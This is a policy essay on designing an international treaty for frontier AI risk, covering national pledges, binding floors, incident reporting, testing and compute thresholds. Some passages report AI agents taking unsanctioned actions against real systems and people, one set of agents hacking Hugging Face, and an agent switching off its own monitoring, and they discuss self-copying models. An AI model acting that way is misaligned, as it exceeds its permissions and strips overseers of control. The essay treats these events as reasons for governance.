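*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 paper from the National University of Singapore, comes closest to the hybrid design. It proposes combining voluntary national commitments with peer accountability and shared global goals, arguing that imposed goals do not attract more members and complete freedom does not produce results. The paper recommends phasing in the agreement, with separate arrangements for different areas of AI and technical help for developing countries.

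Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, would make many more commitments binding. Her 2026 essay in Pearls and Irritations, *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, borrows regular updates and mutual pressure from the climate treaty, and testing, limits and verification from nuclear arms control. Her agreement would include common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards, protection of model weights and independent testing of the riskiest systems. Political bodies could impose consequences on governments that ignored their commitments, which the Paris compliance committee cannot do. Governments would keep some freedom to choose their commitments, but far less than they have in setting an NDC.

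Others reject the climate model. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) points out that governments held annual climate conferences for 21 years before producing what he calls a "meager pact". He wants them to start talks on binding, enforceable AI agreements now, before experts agree on the risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such an agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban research that leads towards superintelligence, cap the size of training runs, and track AI chips to verify the caps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also recommends a common compute threshold.

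According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks other countries should concentrate on how people use the models.

### What existing instruments bind

One treaty on AI exists but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 16 obliges each Party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to those three values. This duty could cover severe risks, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life. Each Party must also have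 an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report within two years of joining and periodically after that.

The exclusions weaken the Convention for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and study it for months before most of the Convention applied.

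The rules on private companies work rather like an NDC. Each Party must address the risks that companies create, but it chooses how. When it signs or ratifies, it declares whether it will apply the Convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change the declaration at any time, in either direction. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promises other appropriate measures and names none, which makes its declaration a real counterpart to the invented state that would address AI risks "as appropriate". (The Convention doesn't require more detail, and Ukraine made its declaration in the middle of a war.)

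In October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council member states, and the EU is not a member.

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron's guests agreed on 9 November 2026, is a political text and creates no legal duties. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s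 Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. Google and Meta did not sign either.

The states and companies promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories also commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but are vaguer about how these would work. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.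 Copies of the declaration differ slightly, as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification as an area of consensus and the Canadian text does not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

| Text | Status | Common to every state | Left to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palacio's agreement | Proposal | Definitions, incident reporting, evaluation standards, independent testing | Further commitments |
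| Superintelligence agreement | Proposal | Caps on training, banned research, chip tracking | Almost nothing about the limits |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force | Risk management, reports, an oversight body | How to deal with companies |
| Paris Declaration | Political text | Promises on evaluation and information sharing | Whether to keep them |

No existing text obliges a state to write down how it will manage severe risks from frontier AI. The treaty in this table mostly doesn't cover the period before a developer releases a model, and the declaration that covers this period is not binding.

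### A draft in six articles

A short treaty could require countries to adopt a national frontier-risk policy. This draft expands the model clause, drawing on what has worked or failed in climate, mercury and AI developer law.

> Article 1. Each Party shall prepare, communicate and maintain a national frontier-risk policy, and shall submit the first one within six months of joining. Each Party decides the content of its policy, subject to Article 2. A "frontier model" is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than a different threshold if the Parties' conference sets one.

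> Article 2. Each policy shall state (a) which models it covers; (b) which companies in the country develop frontier models, and which data centres could train them; (c) what the Party will do about severe risks, and by what dates; (d) who approved the policy, and which agency will carry out each measure, with what powers, staff and budget; and (e) who must report serious incidents, to whom and how quickly. A Party that leaves out an item shall explain why. Parties shall follow any format the conference adopts for this information.

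> Article 3. Each Party shall pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving the objectives of its policy.

> Article 4. By 31 March each year, each Party shall submit a new policy or confirm the current one and give its reasons. It shall also submit an update within 90 days after (a) a company first trains a frontier model in its territory; (b) a company headquartered there first trains one anywhere; or (c) a serious incident involves a model its policy covers.

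> Article 5. Each year, each Party shall publish a list of the frontier models that companies trained in its territory or that companies headquartered there trained elsewhere. For each model, the Party shall state whether it carried out the measures in its policy and, if not, why. It may withhold details to protect security or trade secrets, but shall state what kind of detail it has withheld.

> Article 6. Within seven days of each deadline, the secretariat shall publish the names of Parties that missed it. A committee of twelve independent experts may question a Party about a missing or incomplete submission and shall publish the answer. The committee may point out where a policy is weaker than the Party's previous one or than the published advice of the Party's own agencies. It shall not otherwise judge whether a policy is adequate.

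The figure of 10²⁶ operations, which California also uses, determines only who must list models and file updates, not what anyone must do about the models. The figure will go out of date quickly, so the conference can change it without an amendment. Amendments to the Council of Europe convention, by contrast, need every Party's acceptance.

Governments would probably attack Article 6 first. Its third sentence uses Mayer's comparison between a state and its own assessment and gives the committee slightly more power than the Paris committee has. A government that expected to weaken its policy would want to delete that sentence. American negotiators might also resist Article 3, for the same reasons they resisted a duty to "implement" NDCs.

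### Three invented states

Suppose that three states join. Arden is home to two companies that train frontier models. Belmar has no such company but rents data centres to foreign developers. Corva only uses AI. All three make a serious effort, and their first policies might look like this:

| Item | Arden | Belmar | Corva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every frontier model from a company based there | Every frontier model that a tenant trains in its data centres | Models that hospitals, banks and ministries use for important work |
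| Companies and data centres | Two companies, three data centres | No companies, four data centres | None |
| Main measure | Government testers check each model for help with biological weapons before release, from March 2029 | Data centre operators tell the ministry within seven days when a large training run starts | Public bodies buy only from developers that publish a safety framework |
| Who does it | A new AI agency with 60 staff, which can delay a release | Six officials in the energy ministry, who can inspect sites | Two people in the existing cybersecurity centre |
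| Incidents | Developers report to the agency within 72 hours | Operators report thefts and break-ins within 24 hours | Hospitals and banks report through existing cybersecurity rules |

Corva's reliance on old institutions is realistic. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that four in five of the bodies that govern AI there have mandates older than general-purpose AI.

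In the first year, Arden's two companies train five frontier models, and the agency tests the four that they release. The companies use the fifth only to write their own software. Arden has kept its promise to test models before release, but Article 5 requires it to list all five. Readers can see from the list that the government has not examined a model already in use inside a company. Arden may extend its policy to internal use the following year, but the draft does not require it to.

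Belmar's officials have a harder job, because tenants don't say what they are training. The officials can estimate the size of a run from the hardware. If a tenant uses 50,000 chips and each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the cluster performs 5 × 10¹⁹ per second and reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ after two million seconds, or about 23 days. The ministry can therefore question any tenant that runs a cluster of that size for more than three weeks. But the tenant could carry out 6 × 10²⁵ operations in Belmar and another 6 × 10²⁵ in a country outside the treaty, and neither country's officials would see a run above the threshold.

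The lists can also be checked against each other. If one of Arden's companies trains a model in Belmar, both states must list it. If Belmar lists three such models and Arden lists two, one of them has made a mistake or concealed something.

Corva will probably just confirm its policy each year, which takes little effort. Its hospitals might still be the first to notice that a model behaves dangerously. They would report this to the cybersecurity centre, but none of the six articles obliges Corva to pass the report on to Arden, where the developer is based.

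### The argument in four premises

The case for such a treaty rests on four claims:

1. States will not soon accept common rules about how to manage frontier risks.
2. They will accept common procedures.
3. The procedures will change what governments do.
4. They will do so fast enough to matter for AI.

If the first claim is false, states should negotiate common rules instead. If the second is false, there will be no treaty, or the states that matter won't join it. If either of the others is false, the treaty will produce documents but little safety, or will improve safety too late.

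### Will states refuse common rules?

The Council of Europe talks support the first premise, because the governments that dominated them were democracies with broadly similar values. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found that American officials wanted the text to cover only public uses of AI, partly because Congress had not settled its own policy on companies. Canada, Japan and Britain also pressed for flexibility. EU officials accepted a looser text to attract more members, which they could do because the AI Act would bind EU countries anyway. China took no part, and including it would probably have made agreement harder.

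But those talks took place before AI agents had attacked real systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests, including nineteen events in ten of the institute's evaluation runs. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, think global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, according to Schwab and colleagues, and governments may have to act quickly if one comes. Strict limits would also need few signatures, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and an agreement between their two governments could cover them. Critics could fairly worry that a weak treaty now would use up the political will for a strong one.

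The 1992 climate convention partly answers that worry, since it was fairly weak and governments still negotiated Kyoto's binding targets five years later. A two-state agreement is also harder to reach than it sounds. Palacio notes that the United States and China each believe that falling behind would leave them militarily, economically or politically vulnerable, and the superintelligence proposal depends on chip tracking because it is designed for parties that are not expected to trust each other. A filing treaty wouldn't prevent the two governments from making a deal, and its lists of data centres and models would give inspectors somewhere to start. The premise seems safe for caps on training, at least without a crisis, but less safe for modest common rules such as a duty to report incidents.

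### Will they accept procedures?

Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, but a frontier-risk policy could reveal much more sensitive information than an NDC. A government loses little by publishing its emissions, whereas a list of its largest training runs and the data centres behind them might help a rival estimate its military capacity or choose targets for espionage. The United States and China would not sign even the non-binding Paris Declaration. According to the Harvard International Review article, some scholars also think China stayed out of the Council of Europe convention because it wants to write global rules itself rather than join Western ones.

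Article 5 lets a government withhold sensitive details, and companies already announce many of their largest data centres. The slow ratification of the Council of Europe convention is an imperfect test of support for binding procedures, because it also imposes substantive duties on privacy, equality and legal remedies. But the Paris Agreement entered into force in less than eleven months, while the Convention has still not done so after more than two years.

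This is probably the weakest of the four premises. A treaty could start with five members, as the Council's convention can, and countries like Belmar would make it useful even if Arden stayed out. But without the United States or China, it would reach the companies that train most frontier models only when they rented data centres in member states.

### Will procedures change what governments do?

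Most Parties to the Paris Agreement eventually file their NDCs, and California now requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but nobody has shown that either duty strengthens the content of these documents. A sceptic would say that governments will write down what they already planned. The incentive to do so may be greater for AI than for climate, because a government that fears losing a technological race has a reason to promise little and may see a rival's strict policy as an opportunity.

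Procedures can still help where governments have neglected a problem rather than deliberately ignored it. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body that evaluates AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. A minister who has to state the agency's powers under Article 2(d) might notice this for the first time, and so might the opposition. Schwab and colleagues also cite practitioners who expect voluntary commitments to harden gradually as companies and regulators adopt the same assessments.

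That kind of pressure would probably work best on Belmar and Corva, whose governments may never have considered frontier risks in detail. Arden's government knows the risks, hears regularly from its developers and has strong economic reasons not to regulate them. If its policy is weak, that will probably be deliberate, and requiring it to fill in more sections won't change its mind. The premise is therefore most plausible for the states that contribute least to the danger.

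### Will it happen fast enough?

Perlo's objection about speed is difficult to answer. The Council of Europe set up its first AI committee in September 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its treaty was still not in force seven years later. Even if the six-article draft moved faster, it could still arrive late. If governments began negotiating in January 2027, finished in two years and brought the treaty into force as quickly as the Paris Agreement, the first policies would be due in June 2030. If the slowest governments were 21 months late, as they were with their latest NDCs, the last policies would arrive in 2032.

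But a treaty with binding limits would take at least as long, because governments would also have to agree on the limits and on how to verify them. Perlo advises drafting agreements now so that they are ready when the risks become real, which would be easier for a short procedural text than for a cap on training.

States can also shorten the timetable by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, which international law allows. The nine states that signed the Paris Declaration could go further and publish frontier-risk policies in 2027 under the headings of Article 2, without waiting for a treaty. Other governments could then see what a good policy looks like and how much they would have to disclose to write one. This would not cover the United States or China, and a government could stop whenever it liked. If the worst risks arrive in the next two or three years,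 domestic laws will have to deal with them, because a treaty that governments have yet to negotiate is unlikely to be working by then.

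## Adding a few binding rules beneath the national pledges

A government could comply with all six articles of the draft and still let its companies release untested models, as long as its policy openly allowed this. A few binding rules beneath the national policies would remove that option, but they would also make the treaty harder to join.

### Floors and content rules

A binding floor is a short list of substantive rules that bind every Party, whatever its own policy promises. A minimum-content rule only lists the subjects that every policy must discuss. Under Article 2 of the draft, for example, each policy must state who has to report serious incidents. A government could comply by writing "Developers may report incidents if they wish." A floor could read:

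> Each Party shall require developers in its territory to report serious incidents to a public authority within 72 hours.

Under this rule, the same government would be in breach until it passed a law. Minamata's list of four mining practices is a content rule, because it governs only what a plan must include.

A minimum rule of this kind binds the state, which must then bind its companies. Anyone can check whether a country has a reporting law. If a developer hides an incident despite the law, the state has probably broken the rule only if it made too little effort to enforce the law.

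### How the European Union combines the two

The EU has binding climate targets, and its member states write their own plans for meeting them. The European Climate Law of 2021 commits the EU to cut net emissions by at least 55 per cent between 1990 and 2030 and to reach climate neutrality by 2050. A carbon market limits emissions from power stations, heavy industry and airlines. For most other emissions, including those from cars, heating and farming, the Effort Sharing Regulation gives every member state a binding target for 2030. Richer countries must cut more. Bulgaria's target is a 10 per cent cut from 2005 levels, for example, and Germany's is 50 per cent. Together the national targets amount to a 40 per cent cut.

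Each government decides how to meet its target. Under a 2018 regulation, it writes a ten-year national energy and climate plan and sends a draft to the European Commission, which publishes recommendations. The government must take account of them or publish its reasons for not doing so.

Missing a target has consequences. A country that may emit 50 million tonnes in a year but emits 53 million can borrow from its limit for the next year or buy unused allowances from another member state. If it does neither, the excess is multiplied by 1.08, and the resulting 3.24 million tonnes are added to its count for the following year. The government must also submit a corrective plan, and the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines.

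The EU chose a softer design for renewable energy. Each member state had a binding national target for 2020, but for 2030 only the EU-wide share of 42.5 per cent is binding, and each country sets its own contribution. The Commission can use a formula in the 2018 regulation to identify countries that offered too little.

The binding national targets don't seem to have worked much better than the self-set contributions. In May 2025 the Commission calculated that the national plans would cut emissions under effort sharing by about 38 per cent, against a target of 40, and raise the renewable share to about 41 per cent, against a target of 42.5. The comparison is rough, because cheap solar panels would have helped renewables under either design.

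The latest final plans were due on 30 June 2024. Eleven months later, 89 per cent of member states had submitted theirs (all but Belgium, Estonia and Poland), compared with 66 per cent of Parties to the Paris Agreement after a similar delay.

An AI treaty could copy the EU's division of work, in which a common rule sets the result and a national plan sets the method. But it would not have a Commission or a court with power to fine governments, and its members would not depend on each other for trade and subsidies as EU countries do.

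### Three texts, from thin to thick

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text. Twenty-two leaders initially signed it, representing the European Commission and twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

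They called on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The text is not binding, and its first demand is oddly worded, since only governments can make testing mandatory for a company that doesn't want to do it.

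The countries with the leading developers did not sign. By the next day the list had grown to 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but it still lacked the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

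Five of the original twenty countries also signed the Paris Declaration in November. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, signatories commit to ensure compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Each country still decides how strict its standards are, so the declaration would not set a common minimum even if it were a treaty.

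Rebecca Scholefield and two colleagues propose a much firmer "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It would require audits of any model trained above a compute threshold, and of its developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

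The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². By MIRI's figures, training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both already released by 2025, used at least four times the 10²⁴ limit in each case.

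| | Call for Control | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Political appeal | Proposal | Proposal |
| Common rules | Testing, independent evaluation, shared incident reports | Three kinds of audit above a compute threshold | Ban on large training runs and some research; control of AI chips |
| Who could stop a model | Nobody | Network of safety institutes | A council that the United States and China would lead at first |
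| Room for national choice | Almost complete | Wide below the threshold | Very little on training |

### Reporting serious incidents

Incident reporting has the broadest support. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for systems to report and classify incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

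Victims can expose some breaches. If a developer's government had received no report of an attack, the victim's government could ask why. Victims have included Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, and the Australian government. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion into the government's health database on the day of the Council meeting, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. If an incident has no outside victim, such as when an agent switches off its own monitoring, nobody outside the company is likely to notice unless an employee reports it.

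The United States objects to common rules in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days before the meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But that same week his Treasury secretary proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

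*China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. The channel is much less than a floor of binding rules, because each government decides what to tell the other and companies don't have to report anything. It suggests that the US government objects more to international institutions than to sharing news of accidents. Both governments would probably still insist on an exemption for military systems.

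### Independent testing before deployment

The Call and the conditional treaty both include independent testing. If the rule requires developers to publish the tester's report on the day of release, a missing test is easy to notice, though a poor one is harder to spot. The rule would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

A floor could require that models be tested, but it could not sensibly require that they pass. Scholefield and her colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's warning that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe, partly because small changes to the prompts can alter the results. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade policymakers,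 such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model than without it. Others would put the burden on developers to show that a model is safe.

Some resistance would come from countries that fear exclusion. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies can easily afford extensive testing and verification. Requiring tests only above a compute threshold would spare most small developers. The trusted evaluation that the Call demands in every region would address some of the concern, if someone funded it.

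### Securing model weights

In 2024 a group of leading AI scientists called for exceptionally capable future systems to have security measures that could withstand state-level hackers, according to the University of Oxford (2024). The conditional treaty would also include audits of developers' security.

A state that failed to enforce such a rule might never be caught, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Auditors could examine a company's defences, but no government would want foreign inspectors to record the weaknesses of its best laboratory. A workable rule might let each state use its own auditors and publish only each audit's date and standard.

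The rule would also be awkward for some Parties. The hackers most able to steal a frontier model work for governments, so these Parties would be promising to protect their own models while their spies tried to steal those of other Parties.

Developers that publish their models' weights would object if the rule applied to them. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council that closed American models had refused to help his team defend itself against the July attack, so it used an open Chinese model. He considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI. Exempting open models would satisfy him, but the rule would then not cover models that anyone can download.

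### Prohibited uses and capabilities

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Council that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2025, a group of AI experts and public figures had called for international "red lines" by the end of 2026. Gizmodo noted that the group gave only examples of what to prohibit but asked for auditable verification and an independent body to oversee the agreement.

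Many countries would sign a ban on a particular use of AI, such as making biological weapons, but it would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits the weapons, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires countries to have laws against private groups that try to make them. Such a ban is also hard to check. The 1972 treaty has no inspectorate, the United States and Russia accuse each other of violating it, and the best-known breach was not officially confirmed until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

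Banning a capability would do more, because the ban would apply to a model before anybody misused it. States might agree not to allow models that can copy themselves onto other computers without human help. However, only testing would reveal a breach, and the tests have the weaknesses already described. Armed forces would also resist any ban on capabilities they want, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software.

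### A compute threshold that triggers oversight

Proposed compute thresholds vary widely. Scholefield and her colleagues list international oversight thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Most domestic laws start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

The threshold determines how inspectors could notice a breach. In the fictional state of Belmar, officials had about 23 days to notice a cluster of 50,000 chips before it reached 10²⁶ operations. The same cluster would reach 10²⁴ in less than six hours. With a threshold that low, watching for long training runs is useless, and inspectors have to know at all times what the chips are doing.

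MIRI accepts this consequence in its draft, which would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At the same speed per chip, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² in about a week, so a small company could still train a model without the required approval. To find hidden chips, the draft relies on supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections at short notice, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies.

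A threshold that requires only notification would meet less resistance than a cap. Even so, a register of chips would reveal much about military capacity, and China might also fear exposing chips it obtained despite American export controls, which Xi wants loosened. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, but China could still reject inspections that Americans help to run.

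### Ceilings, absentees and protocols

Governments may treat a binding minimum as all they need to do. The Netherlands did something like this when it gave up its own goal of a 30 per cent emissions cut and adopted the EU's 20 per cent target. A clause that allows stricter national rules may not prevent this, since the Dutch were always free to do more. The risk may be lower with rules about conduct than with numerical limits, because a government that requires incident reports still has to decide what to do about training.

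The other danger is losing members. Suppose companies train 100 frontier models a year, 90 of them in two countries that refuse any testing floor, and no government currently requires outside tests. A treaty with a floor would get the other ten models tested. Now suppose every country joins a treaty with only a filing duty. If filing led governments to require tests for one model in twenty, five models would be tested, and the floor would do better. If it led them to require tests for one in five, twenty would be tested, and the floor would do worse. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real effect of filing.

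Putting the floor in a separate protocol would avoid the choice. The willing states would join both texts and test their ten models, while the two large countries would join only the main treaty and test perhaps four or five of theirs. Some governments that would have accepted the floor as a condition of membership might then stay out of the protocol, as the United States stayed out of Kyoto while remaining in the 1992 climate convention.

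The treaties on the ozone layer are the most encouraging precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required research and cooperation but no specific cuts. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits on the chemicals that deplete ozone. Its members can tighten existing limits by a large majority vote, without new ratifications, and in 1990 they replaced a planned halving of the main chemicals with a complete phase-out. They also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made staying out expensive.

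Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, doubts that restrictions on AI can wait for a second stage, because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear while AI progress is fast and exponential. He would reverse the order, so that restrictions apply from the start and members decide later when to relax them. Governments would then have to begin with the thick agreement, which they are least ready to sign.

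### When a state leaves

Finke assumes that NATO members and China have accepted a cap on training compute. He recommends that the cap last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions under which members could safely raise it. If members can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the cap for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

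Four months is a short notice period for withdrawal. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer ones, and the Paris Agreement requires a year. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members with a one-year notice period would still be bound long after that country had started training models there. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. But under general treaty law, members usually can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, and American presidents would then have a weaker case for joining without the Senate.

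The damage from a member's exit depends on what the binding rules cover. If one member leaves a treaty on incident reporting, the others lose its reports but have no reason to stop sending their own. A major power's exit from a compute cap does more damage, because every remaining member has to ask whether it is falling behind. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. When Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, the treaty ended for everyone two years later.

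Withdrawing from the agreement doesn't excuse earlier breaches or repeal national laws. A government that had passed a reporting law to meet the binding rules would need its parliament to repeal that law, whereas it could abandon a self-set policy by not renewing it. Binding rules have this advantage even for a country whose next government might withdraw, as the United States has twice done from the Paris Agreement.

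### When a thin floor is better than none

A few binding rules help only if they require something that at least some members don't already do. Outsiders must also be able to notice breaches, or the rules will mostly reassure people without protecting them. Requirements to report incidents and publish independent test results meet both conditions fairly well. Breaches of rules on model weight security or bans on particular uses are hard for outsiders to notice, though a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons might still be worth including as a statement of agreement.

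Which countries join matters less for a few binding minimum rules than for a cap on compute. A group of states without the United States or China could still require reports from any company that sells to their hospitals and banks, as California and the EU already regulate developers based elsewhere. A compute cap without those two countries would leave out most of the training it was meant to limit.

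The case for leaving out common rules is strongest if the United States and China would file national policies only under a treaty without them. Their lists of models and data centres would probably be worth more than an incident rule that neither accepted, and the other members could put that rule in a protocol. If both countries would stay out anyway, there is little reason to weaken the treaty for them.
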